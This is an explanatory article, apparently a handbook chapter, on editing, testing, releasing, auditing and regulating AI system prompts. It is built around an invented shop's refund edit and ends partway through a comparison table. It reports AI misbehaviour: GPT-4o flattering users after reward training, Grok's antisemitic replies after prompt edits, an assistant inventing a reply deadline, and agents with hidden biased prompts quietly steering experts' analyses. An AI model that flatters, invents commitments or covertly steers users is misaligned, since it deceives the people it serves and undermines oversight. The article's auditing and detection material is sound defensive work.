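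Training was the more likely cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

A prompt edit can help before anyone knows the cause of a fault, and its success doesn't show that the old wording caused the fault. OpenAI says it meant the edit to mitigate "much of the negative impact", but gives no measurement of how much flattery remained. The edit was useful mainly because it took effect during the day or so that the full rollback took.

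An ordinary deployer should first find out what changed just before the fault appeared. If the deployer had edited the prompt, restoring the old one is safer than writing a new line under pressure. If the model had changed, the deployer can go back to the earlier version while the provider still offers it. An emergency patch to the prompt makes sense when neither fix is possible, or to limit the harm until one is in place. The deployer can skip the waiting period if the live prompt is clearly doing more harm than the patch is likely to do, but should still run the full test suite on the patch afterwards.

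### When the model changes under the prompt

A prompt can also go wrong when the model changes, even if nobody edits the prompt. In November 2026, OpenAI told developers that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely than earlier models by default and that they should revisit instructions such as "be concise" when they switch to it (Southern, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, November 18, 2026). An instruction that used to shorten rambling answers might now remove information the customer needs.

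Whether a prompt should ask for brevity has changed from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes that model as more concise than GPT-5.5 and warns that old brevity instructions can make its answers too short. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, formatted answers. A deployer that moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and then to GPT-6 Astra might have had good reason to delete "be concise" and later put it back.

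A model that follows instructions better can also cause problems, because it may act on a careless line that an older model mostly ignored. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better and is also more sensitive to instructions in other files it can read. The company strongly recommends auditing those files.

The position of a system prompt can change even when its wording stays the same. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's main programming interface places the text from its "instructions" field after the conversation input. This would move the prompt of a deployer that uses that field, and models can treat early and late instructions differently.

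OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives a procedure for changing models:

1. Switch the model and leave the prompt as it is.
2. Set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, to match the old model's.
3. Run the test suite to get a baseline.
4. If something got worse, adjust the prompt.
5. Rerun the suite after each small change.

The second step keeps a deployer from turning reasoning off by accident. The default reasoning effort was "medium" for GPT-5 but "none" for GPT-5.2, so a deployer that had never set it would have lost reasoning just by changing the model's name.

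Changing one thing at a time helps because two simultaneous changes can hide each other's effects. Suppose the shop switches models and deletes a line from the prompt on the same day, and the share of valid requests that the assistant files drops from 96% to 90%. The new model may have caused the whole drop, or it may have improved filing while the deletion lowered the share by more than six points. The developer can find out by running both prompts on both models, which takes four runs of the test suite.

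A deployer can't always keep everything else the same. GPT-6.2 Astra has no "none" setting for reasoning effort, so a deployer that used "none" with its previous model has to change to "low" when it switches. The sycophancy episode also suggests testing the final combination of model and prompt, even after testing each change separately.

### Pinning a version, and what happens when it ends

Deployers can prevent most surprises by *pinning* a version, which means requesting a dated snapshot of a model, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An undated name such as "gpt-5-mini" is an alias that the provider can point to a different snapshot.

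Parts of the system around a pinned model can still change. OpenAI runs safety classifiers on GPT-5.6's answers. These classifiers sometimes block or delay legitimate requests, and OpenAI says it keeps changing these safeguards. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend running regression tests continuously, not only before a release. A small shop could run a few dozen cases every night, with an alert when the pass rate falls below its usual range.

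Pinning also works only until the provider retires the snapshot. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after the date in its name, and recommends GPT-5.5 as the replacement. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether moving from the dated gpt-5-mini snapshot to the undated alias is a safe way to migrate. Even if the alias keeps working, the developer would lose the control that pinning provided, because the model behind the alias can change again.

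A model that OpenAI lists as "deprecated" still works until its shutdown date, so nothing in the product will look wrong. OpenAI announces retirements by email and in its documentation, and someone at the deployer has to read these announcements. Notice can be shorter than the usual minimum if there are safety or compliance concerns, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*. A deployer should therefore test the likely replacement as soon as it becomes available. Zhou notes that in regulated products, a significant shift in behavior may also require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

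### Clearing out old patches

Deployers tend to add a line to the prompt after every incident, and few people want to delete a line that might be preventing a problem. After two years, a prompt can contain dozens of fixes for models that the deployer no longer uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every old instruction, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track and the extra detail can make newer ones answer mechanically.

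OpenAI reports that in a sample of its internal tests of coding agents on GPT-5.6, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut costs by 33% to 67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional, and a coding agent's prompt is usually much longer than a shop's, so the shop shouldn't expect similar savings from deleting a line or two.

Deployers should retest a patch when they change models, when the policy behind it changes, or when another repair has removed its cause. Rerunning the test suite without the patch can show whether it still has an effect, but only if the suite contains cases that would trigger the old fault. A patch for a rare but serious failure may look useless in ordinary tests.

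When two models share a prompt, the deployer may have to keep a line for one and drop it for the other. According to advice on GPT-6 Astra reprinted in The Code, guidance that helps the cheaper Sol and Luna models may constrain Astra too much.

Deleting a patch is also an edit, so it should go through the same review and staged release as adding one. Deployers should then remove the old text from the code as well as from the prompt. In July 2025, a code update at xAI brought back instructions that the company had already deprecated.

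### Releasing the refund edit

The support manager in the invented shop reads the new prompt, checks it against the refund policy and approves it. Only the developer and one colleague can publish prompts, and the software requires the manager's approval each time.

About 400 customers a month ask for refunds they aren't entitled to. If valid requests are three times as common, as they were in the 200 conversations the manager read, there are about 1,200 of those. The release then looks like this:

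| Stage | Share of customers | Length | Refund requests outside the policy | Refund requests within the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 5% | 2 days | about 1 | about 4 |
| Main trial | 25% | 14 days | about 47 | about 140 |
| Full release | 100% | open-ended | about 400 a month | about 1,200 a month |

The first check can reveal only gross faults, such as an assistant that stops answering. During the main trial, staff read every refund conversation with the new prompt, about 13 a day. The manager writes down three conditions, any of which will bring the old prompt back:

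- The assistant makes four or more false promises.
- It fails to file 12 or more valid requests. The old prompt misses about 4%, which would be 5 or 6 out of 140.
- It reveals another customer's order even once.

The first threshold separates a good edit from a useless one fairly well. If the new prompt still failed 18% of the time, like the old one, the trial would produce four or more false promises about 98% of the time, compared with about 1% if the true failure rate is 2%. The support lead on duty can order a rollback without asking the manager.

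During the main trial, about 140 customers outside the policy will still get the old prompt, and the model will make false promises to about 25 of them. With the new prompt, it would probably make about 3. Waiting will therefore cost the shop about $900 if it honors the extra 22 promises at $40 each. The manager still decides to wait, because the earlier draft lost valid requests. If that draft had gone to everyone for two weeks, about 75 more customers would have been left waiting for a refund that nobody was processing.

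The trial produces two false promises and seven missing requests, so none of the conditions applies. Two failures in 47 are compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 14.5%. That whole range is below 18%, but it is too wide to confirm the 2% from the replays.

The staff who read the conversations also find a new fault. Nine customers asked how long staff would take to decide, and the assistant told five of them "within 24 hours", a figure it had not been given. The test suite had no such question because customers had no reason to ask it when the assistant was promising them refunds under the old prompt. Staff answer within one working day, so a customer who writes on a Friday evening may wait until Monday.

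The new prompt is still much better than the old one, so the manager keeps it but doesn't widen the release. The developer adds the correct time to the prompt and the nine questions to the suite, reruns all the tests and restarts the 14-day trial. This time the staff find no invented deadlines and none of the three conditions applies, so the shop gives the prompt to everyone. The manager also schedules a retest of the refund lines for the week the order tool starts returning "eligible" or "not eligible".

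## Keeping a record that an outside auditor can check

Suppose a customer of the invented shop complains to a consumer organization in December that the assistant promised her a refund on October 15 and staff then refused it. The shop was in the middle of its trial that day, with a quarter of customers on the new prompt and the rest on the old one. Unless the shop can tell which prompt her conversation used, nobody can say whether the new refund rule failed or the assistant never had it.

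A system prompt is *auditable* if an outsider can establish what text the model received at a given time, why the deployer put it there, which effects the deployer tested it for, and whether it had those effects in real conversations.

### What the text alone can settle

A copy of the prompt gives an auditor only part of what they need. Neumann and colleagues point out that governing a system through its instructions assumes that the text shows what the system is meant to do, and that the system then does it. Reading the prompt helps an auditor check the first assumption but hardly helps with the second. Anyone who read the shop's wording C would conclude that the assistant files a request for every customer within the policy, but in the first full test it stopped doing so in about 20 of 150 cases.

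It is often impossible to guess why a line is in a system prompt. For example, a reader who found the ban on goblins in Codex's instructions would not have worked out that a reward for a "nerdy" style had caused the problem.

The deployer's copy of the prompt may also be incomplete, because the model reads text from other parties. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the prompt "current date" through OpenAI's programming interface and got the right date back, although he had supplied no date. Another user extracted what appears to be the hidden text, including a setting of 3 out of 10 for how wordy answers should be. Willison couldn't confirm that the text was genuine, but when he asked GPT-5 about the setting, it answered "about 3/10". A deployer can record everything it controls and note that the provider may add text that the deployer can't see.

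### The change record

A *change record* is a dated entry that states what someone edited in a prompt, why, who approved it and how the edited prompt performed in tests. Many deployers would have trouble reconstructing one afterwards. Tian and colleagues list untested prompt changes and prompts written directly into program code among the common defects of software built on language models.

The shop's record for the refund edit could look like this:

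| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact text | Full prompt attached. Removed: the line about leaving every customer satisfied. Added: wording C, the order to file a request before answering, the time staff take to reply, and the line on admitting to instructions |
| Hash | Old prompt 51d0…, first trial 4e1b…, released version a93f… |
| Other layers | Dated copy of the help pages; no reminders inserted later in the chat; no output filter; provider's own message unknown |
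| Model and settings | Name of the dated snapshot; temperature and reasoning effort, including any left at the default |
| Tools | Order lookup, help-page search, refund request; full descriptions attached |
| Reason | False promises in 9 of 50 conversations with customers outside the policy |
| Author and approver | Developer; support manager |
| Test suite | Version 3, with 929 cases; new pass standard for the 150 refunds within the policy |
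| Results by slice | First draft, rejected: refunds within the policy, 22 broke and 2 fixed; refunds outside it, 1 broke and 8 fixed. Released version: counts for every slice attached |
| Results with customers | First trial: 2 false promises in 47 conversations, 7 of about 140 valid requests not filed, 5 invented deadlines. Second trial: no invented deadlines |
| Known failures | Some false promises remain: 2% in replays of one conversation, and anywhere from 0.5% to 14.5% on the first trial's evidence |
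| Release | October 5–6, 5% of customers; October 7–20, 25%; October 26 to November 8, 25% with the reply time added; everyone from November 9 |
| Rollback condition | In a trial: four false promises, 12 unfiled valid requests, or one disclosure of another customer's order. The support lead on duty decides |
| Next review | The week the order tool starts returning "eligible" or "not eligible" |

A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a text. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. If the application stores the hash with every conversation, the shop can look up the October 15 chat and see which prompt it used.

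The application should compute the hash from the assembled text that goes to the model, not from a file that someone believes is in use. xAI's July 2025 failure began with a code update that brought old instructions back, and a hash of the intended prompt would not have shown the change. The application should log parts that change with every conversation, such as the date or the customer's name, separately from the hashed text, or every chat will have its own hash.

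A hash alone doesn't stop the shop from rewriting its history, because the shop could invent both the text and the hash in December and date them October. To rule that out, it can send each hash to an outside party on the day of the release. The hash doesn't reveal the wording, and in a dispute the shop can produce the text for anyone to check against it. This shows only that the text existed on that day, so the auditor still has to find out whether the model was given it.

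The record should also include rejected drafts. Each additional attempt makes it more likely that a bad version passes by luck, and an auditor who sees only the version that passed can't tell how many drafts failed before it.

### What companies publish

No provider publishes anything close to such a record for its own products, but three publish at least some of the text.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* gives dated prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps. In mid-August 2026 it covered 17 models, going back to July 2024, and its newest entry was for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24. Where a model has several entries, Anthropic marks the changes in bold, so an auditor can date a particular line. For example, Willison found that a passage allowing Claude to insist on respectful treatment from rude users was in the first prompt for Opus 4.5, and that Anthropic had added it to two other models'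 prompts on November 19, 2025.

Each entry gives only a model, a date and the prompt, so a reader doesn't learn why Anthropic added that passage or how it affected Claude's answers. Anthropic calls these the "core" prompts, which suggests that instructions for particular tools and features may be missing. The page also doesn't cover the API or Claude Code, so the word limit that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 was outside its scope, although Anthropic's entry for Opus 4.7 has the same date as the limit.

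Models since the Claude 4.6 generation have only one dated entry each. Anthropic says this is because each model name now refers to a single fixed snapshot. But a company can change the prompt of a fixed model, so a single entry doesn't by itself rule out later edits.

xAI publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps every earlier version. In July 2025, Grok had no surname, searched the web when users asked for one and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI added an instruction to avoid such searches, and later appended the words "even when asked". The history thus shows that xAI revised the patch, though not which failure prompted the revision. xAI explained the original edits in a public statement, but the passage that Willison reprints has no test results.

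More seriously, Willison found that the repository's published history did not include a line about not being afraid to offend, which xAI partly blamed for the antisemitic posts. xAI was updating the repository by hand at the time, and he recommended having the software publish each prompt automatically when it goes live. The edit behind Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025 never became public either, so researchers who wanted to test a detection method on it had to write their own biased prompt.

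OpenAI's Codex is open source, and its published files include some text that the program inserts during a conversation. Willison found that version 0.128.0, from April 2026, adds one of two prompts at the end of a turn when a user has set the agent a goal. A published system prompt would not have contained them. The files belong to numbered versions of the program, so a reader can match the text to a release more easily than with xAI's repository. But the files don't show messages that OpenAI adds on its own servers, and OpenAI didn't publish how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins with and without the famous line about them. For ChatGPT's study mode, Willison had to extract the prompt himself.

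Publishing a prompt can make it harder to check. When a user got Grok 4 Heavy to print what appeared to be its instructions, Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and repeated the published prompt of the ordinary Grok 4 instead.

### Testing which prompt is running

An outsider can check a published prompt without asking the model to recite it. The method is to run a copy of the system with that prompt and see whether its answers differ from those of the live product by more than chance. Levin and colleagues developed a test of this kind, Prompt Detective, in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). They designed it for companies that suspect someone has copied their prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted it to detect changes in a product over time. It works as follows:

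1. The auditor writes *n* questions and puts each of them *k* times to the live product and *k* times to the reference copy.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The auditor averages the vectors from each system, which gives μ₁ and μ₂, and calculates their cosine similarity:

> *s* = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

4. For each question, a program pools the 2*k* answers, shuffles them, deals them into two new groups of *k* and calculates *s* again. It repeats this many times.
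5. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which *s* is as low as the real value or lower. If *p* is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ. Otherwise the evidence is insufficient.

If both systems have the same prompt, it makes no difference which system wrote which answer, so the real grouping should look like any of the shuffled groupings. Shuffling within each question keeps differences between questions from affecting the result.

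Kröger and Barkett tried the test on pairs of prompts. In most pairs, one prompt was neutral and the other added a religious or political slant. The remaining pairs were controls with identical prompts. The table shows their total results across the models they tested.

| Experiment | Models | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious slant | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
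| Belief in a conspiracy theory | The same three | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Christian conservative slant in xAI's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Overall, the test missed 2.2% of the changes and raised a false alarm in 2.6% of the controls. The conspiracy result is the most impressive, because the prompt told the model not to mention its belief and the questions were about politics in general. The Grok result is weaker than it looks, because all 37 detections are of a single edit that the researchers wrote by hand. Most of the other prompts were a sentence or two long, so an added belief made up much of the text. A small change to one rule among forty could be much harder to detect.

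The test can also be too sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can cause a detectable shift, so a positive result doesn't mean anything important has changed. A new model version, a different temperature or a changed help page could also produce a positive result. An auditor who tests a product every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes, so the threshold needs a Bonferroni correction.

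A negative result shows only that the answers to the questions asked didn't differ detectably. If an auditor asked the shop's assistant only about parcels, the old and new prompts might look identical. Questions about late returns would easily reveal a difference, but the line on how long staff take to reply would show up only if someone asked about that.

The reference copy is the hardest part to get because it needs the same model, settings, tools and documents as the live product. An auditor working with the shop could build one from the change record, but a customer could not. Without a reference copy, an outsider can save answers now and compare them with later ones, as Kröger and Barkett propose. This comparison can show that something changed, but not whether the original prompt was the published one.

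### Telling a changed prompt from a changed model

A deployer can also be wrong about which model it is using. *AgentProv*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, cites a survey of companies that resell access to models, in which 11 of 24 services failed an identity check. One sold the small open-weight model GLM-4-9B as GPT-5. A deployer that bought from such a company would unknowingly record the wrong model.

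Several tests compare a service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to offer. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two sets of answers, much as Prompt Detective does. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer per question from the service. It compares that answer with 100 from a local copy, ranking all of them by how predictable their words are to the local model. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so answers that cluster at one end show that something differs.

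This test was good at detecting hidden prompts meant to remove a model's safety rules. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that received such a prompt from none to all, and the average chance of detection was 86% to 90%. But the test almost never detected when a service used mildly compressed versions of two of the models. It also requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model.

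Tests that compare the wording of outputs often mistake a new prompt for a new model. Wang and colleagues took five small open-weight models and changed only the system message, using a single space, a short generic line or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues' test did so in 8. Some of the resellers that failed the survey's identity check may therefore have added a hidden prompt rather than swapped the model.

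Wang and colleagues' own test distinguishes models by the tools they choose. Each model receives an ordinary request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could all do the job. Models pick up stable preferences among such tools in training, and a short system prompt rarely changes them. With 20 requests repeated 50 times each, the test told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised only one false alarm in 15 comparisons. It costs less than a dollar per service.

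The wording tests' false alarms are useful to an auditor interested in prompts, because a real change in the prompt causes them. If the wording has shifted but the choice of tools hasn't, a changed prompt is a more likely explanation than a changed model. To look for hidden prompts, an auditor can also compare the number of input tokens a service reports with the length of the message. In a scan of 75 services on the platform OpenRouter, 44% reported a different count from the one the model's official format would give, in some cases because of hidden prompts.

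Wang and colleagues applied these checks to nine services. Model Equality Testing flagged all five that had extra tokens, while the tool test flagged only the one with the most, 25. But Model Equality Testing also flagged three of the four services without extra tokens, so differences in wording have other causes as well, and nobody outside those companies knows what they were running.

A hidden system prompt doesn't disguise the model very well. In *Forty Questions* (2026), 14 models answered 31 questions four times, using one word for each answer. A program then picked the right model out of 94 candidates every time when there was no system prompt, 94% of the time with a generic prompt, and 91% of the time with an invented persona. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) checks closed models bought through a reseller by comparing how often the reseller's service picks particular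 letters, numbers or colors with how often the provider's own service does.

### Influence that no single answer reveals

Auditors often start by reading transcripts. This works for a false promise, which is visible in the answer, but it can miss a prompt that biases a product's advice while leaving each answer reasonable.

Anthropic tested how much this matters. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal analysis an invented case, in which a farming cooperative wanted its advisory program evaluated, and had them work on it with Claude Code. Each specialist had to make four choices, each between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They then recommended either expanding the program or ending it. Without telling the participants, the researchers flipped a coin for each decision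 to determine which option the agent would favor.

A hidden system prompt gave the agent its bias, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. The prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports that participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected if the lean had no effect. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

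The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, moving it by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The stakes were also low, and Jana Lasser, a researcher at the University of Graz, suspects that people are easier to sway on tasks that matter less to them (*Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, 2026).

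An auditor who read one of these transcripts would find an honest argument for a sensible method. The participants' explanations wouldn't help much either, since most didn't mention the agent. The researchers could detect the influence only by comparing many people whose agents had opposite biases.

The invented shop could have the same problem if someone added the line "When two products suit the customer equally well, suggest our own brand." Every suggestion would be defensible. An auditor with the change record would quickly find the line and could measure its effect by asking for 100 recommendations with it and 100 without it. Someone without the record could count how often the assistant suggests the shop's own brand, but wouldn't know how often it would do so without the line. The same bias could come from the model's training, in which case even the complete prompt would not reveal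 it.

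## What government rules say about system prompts

The fictional shop keeps its change record because its manager wants one. Few government documents mention system prompts, and most of those apply to public bodies or to the companies that train the most advanced models. These documents require the text of a prompt more often than evidence of its effects.

### United States: the prompt as evidence of neutrality

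President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

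The order binds agencies and applies to vendors through their contracts. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. A vendor may disclose the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents to show that it is open about any ideological judgments. The order doesn't offer this option for truth-seeking.

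*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, lists four things agencies must request from every vendor of a language model: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. The system prompt is not among these required items.

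An agency can buy a model without seeing any prompts, but it may ask for more information if its planned use calls for it. Three of these requests involve system prompts. The agency can request the developer's instructions to the model, particularly on what to do when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It can ask about tools for adding its own instructions. It can also ask a reseller to disclose any prompt or filter the reseller has added to another company's model.

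The memorandum is in force and expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the subject in May. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems or AI that a contractor uses for its own administration.

The main change in 2026 came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. In June it published a draft contract clause in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft required contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" under the two principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. It also gave separate duties to four kinds of company in the supply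 chain (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*), and some of those companies may not know they are supporting a federal contract. After taking up some public comments, GSA issued the clause on October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*), so vendors should work from the October text, not the June draft.

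According to an article in Lawfare, neutrality is hard to enforce because a model's answers vary randomly. Measuring it therefore takes many answers. The memorandum lets agencies ask for a vendor's bias tests and methods, but it doesn't specify how many cases to test or what score counts as a pass.

### European Union: the prompt as part of a specification

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, so a provider that doesn't sign must show its compliance another way. According to the European Commission, the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing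 them a year after that date.

Under this chapter, a provider sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must include a specification of how the provider intends the model to behave: the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. The people who evaluate the model for the provider also receive the specification.

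One model can run with many system prompts, and the Code doesn't make clear which ones the report must include. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that the report must include the prompts of all the provider's own products that use the model. The prompts of other companies that build on the model are probably not covered, because the provider can't foresee them when it releases the model. This reading would leave out the shop's prompt and those of most deployers, but it is one researcher's interpretation, not an official ruling.

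The Code also defines a system prompt as something the model receives before the user's interaction begins. Read literally, this definition excludes text an application inserts later, such as a reminder after each customer message or the prompts Codex adds at the end of a turn. The AI Office could still ask about such text, since it can request a detailed description of how a provider has built the model into its products.

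Chan suggests three ways for the AI Office to check that the prompts it receives are the ones in use. It can ask the provider whether the prompts are up to date, compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and request documents on how the provider prevents unauthorized changes. Extracted prompts are weak evidence, because a model can make up rules and repeat them consistently. The third check would have been useful at xAI before the unauthorized prompt edit of May 2025.

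### United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has the most specific provision on prompt edits, which is that developers should keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how a system works. "Developers" includes anyone who adapts an AI system, so a company that writes a prompt for a rented model probably qualifies. The code also requires version control and an audit trail for prompts, and recommends being able to restore a "known good state". However, the code is voluntary, and developers do not have to share the log.

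In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI adopted *EN 304 223*, a standard based on the same principles. Anyone who claims to meet it must still keep an audit trail for prompts. According to AI News, the standard also requires new security tests after certain changes, and companies that run AI systems must check their logs for gradual changes in behavior. A one-sentence edit to a refund rule may be too small to require new security tests.

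Three other governments' documents mention prompts more briefly, as Neumann and colleagues report in *Prompt Governance?*:

- The UK's Data and AI Ethics Framework, updated in December 2025, is guidance for the public sector. It advises project teams to document their system prompts and make sure that operators understand how the system works in different situations.
- Singapore's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models, a consultation draft from June 2025, proposes tests of how system prompts affect problems such as disclosing data and filtering too much.
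- Australia's Digital Transformation Agency applies change controls to models, prompts and data sets in its own trial of language models that evaluate procurement applications. The aim is to document the method used for each panel so that the results are consistent and the agency can defend them.

Singapore's draft is the only one of the three that focuses on what a prompt does to the answers.

### When an edit could create a legal duty

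None of these documents requires an ordinary shop to report a prompt edit. But an edit can change which law applies to a product, or make the product break a law that never mentions prompts.

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of the system's provider. ETSI's standard also notes that a company running an AI system can become a provider under the Act if it changes the system. The shop's refund rule would not have this effect, but an employer that edited a general office assistant's prompt so that it ranked applicants could take on the provider's duties, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

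A shop is more likely to run into trouble by editing the assistant's personality. The AI Act generally requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A line such as "You are Anna from our support team, and you never mention AI" could create a legal risk in the EU or California. Ordinary consumer law may also apply to a false promise about a refund, whichever line of the prompt caused it.

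### What the research says about relying on the text

Neumann and colleagues compared the policy documents with the research. They started with 923 database records from 2022 to 2025, read 373 papers in full and kept 287 that made a distinct claim about what system-level instructions can achieve. They labeled each claim as supporting or doubting the idea that instructions can achieve a particular goal, and sorted the goals into eight groups. The first six groups in the table concern the AI system's behavior, and the last two the prompt itself.

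| Goal | Claim in favor | Claim against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's values | Stating values explicitly can reduce unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values more reliably than ones a user defines |
| Accessibility | People can change behavior by editing ordinary text | A readable prompt can still have unpredictable effects |
| Adaptability | Prompts can create specialized assistants | Models lose track of rules in long or conflicting prompts |
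| Performance | Instructions for a specific field can raise accuracy | Some studies find no effect, and fine-tuning can do better |
| Stability | Explicit priorities help keep behavior consistent | More rules or a different order can make answers less stable |
| Security | Defensive prompts can block many attacks | Attackers can extract prompts or use them to attack the model |
| Implementation | Repeated testing and revision improve a prompt | Automatic rewriting can drift from the intended meaning |
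| Auditability | Good records let auditors trace a prompt across decisions | Frequent edits make it hard to tell which version was active |

The researchers found only eight policy documents that discussed system-level instructions in any depth. Such rules assume that the text shows what a company intends and that the model will behave accordingly, but the researchers conclude that the research doesn't reliably support either assumption. A government that relies on these assumptions may get a "false sense of control", and a company can satisfy a disclosure rule with a carefully written prompt that has little effect on the model.

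The review counts and sorts claims but doesn't repeat the experiments or trace how the claims changed over time. Some of the contradictions probably come from differences between models, which were large in IH-Benchmark. This strengthens the researchers' warning, because a regulator who reads only the prompt can't tell which result to expect. However, they give no example of a regulator being misled, so the false sense of control is a plausible risk rather than an observed effect.

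### Gaps in the US and EU texts

The US memorandum mentions system prompts under training, controls and third-party changes but not under model evaluations. Neumann and colleagues take this to imply that reading the prompt is enough. Agencies can still request bias tests, which would measure the prompt's effect if the vendor ran them on the finished product, but the memorandum doesn't require the vendor to do so.

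They also criticize the memorandum for treating prompts as fixed and not requiring records of changes to them. A footnote partly addresses this by advising agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features or components. However, a vendor could reasonably argue that rewording a sentence in a prompt doesn't add a feature or component.

The researchers say the EU Code lacks version numbers for prompts, change logs, and rules on when an edited prompt needs a new evaluation. They add that the Code doesn't deal with layers of instructions from several companies. However, the Code does require a changelog for the provider's report, which contains the system prompt. The changelog must give a version number, a date and the reasons for each update. Providers must update the report after certain events, including serious incidents and material changes in how they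 use the model. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months.

A prompt edit isn't on the list of events, though, and the changelog covers changes to the report, not every version of the prompt users receive. A report updated every six months could omit a change as brief as the one behind Grok's antisemitic posts, unless the provider treated the result as a serious incident.

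### The case for disclosure anyway

A deployer can disclose its system prompt in minutes because the text already exists, while the invented shop's test suite requires hundreds of graded conversations. If regulators waited until every company could provide good test results, they might get nothing from smaller ones.

Disclosure may also deter hidden instructions, because a company that expects outsiders to read its prompt has a reason not to tell the model to favor a political view or the company's own products. Deterrence could matter most when each answer looks reasonable, as the biased agents' answers did in Anthropic's study of specialists. There is little evidence on how strong the deterrent is, and it works only if the published text is complete, which xAI's was not.

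A disclosed prompt also gives evaluators a standard to test against. If an assistant refuses a refund, a tester can't tell from the answer alone whether the company wanted it to. Chan argues that a specification provides a baseline for spotting deviations from intended behavior, and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update as an example.

Neumann and colleagues accept disclosure as a starting point. They want governments to combine it with tests of the prompt's effects, records of each version and the reasons for it, and pass marks that a company must meet before release. So the disagreement is mainly about whether a rule that requires only the text is worth having. Such a rule is probably useful for finding deliberate instructions, but it does little to detect instructions that the model ignores.

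### What the shop's record would satisfy

The table compares the shop's change record with each set of rules as if the rules applied. For the US row, that means supposing that a federal agency bought the assistant for its own online store.

| Rules | What the record would supply | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
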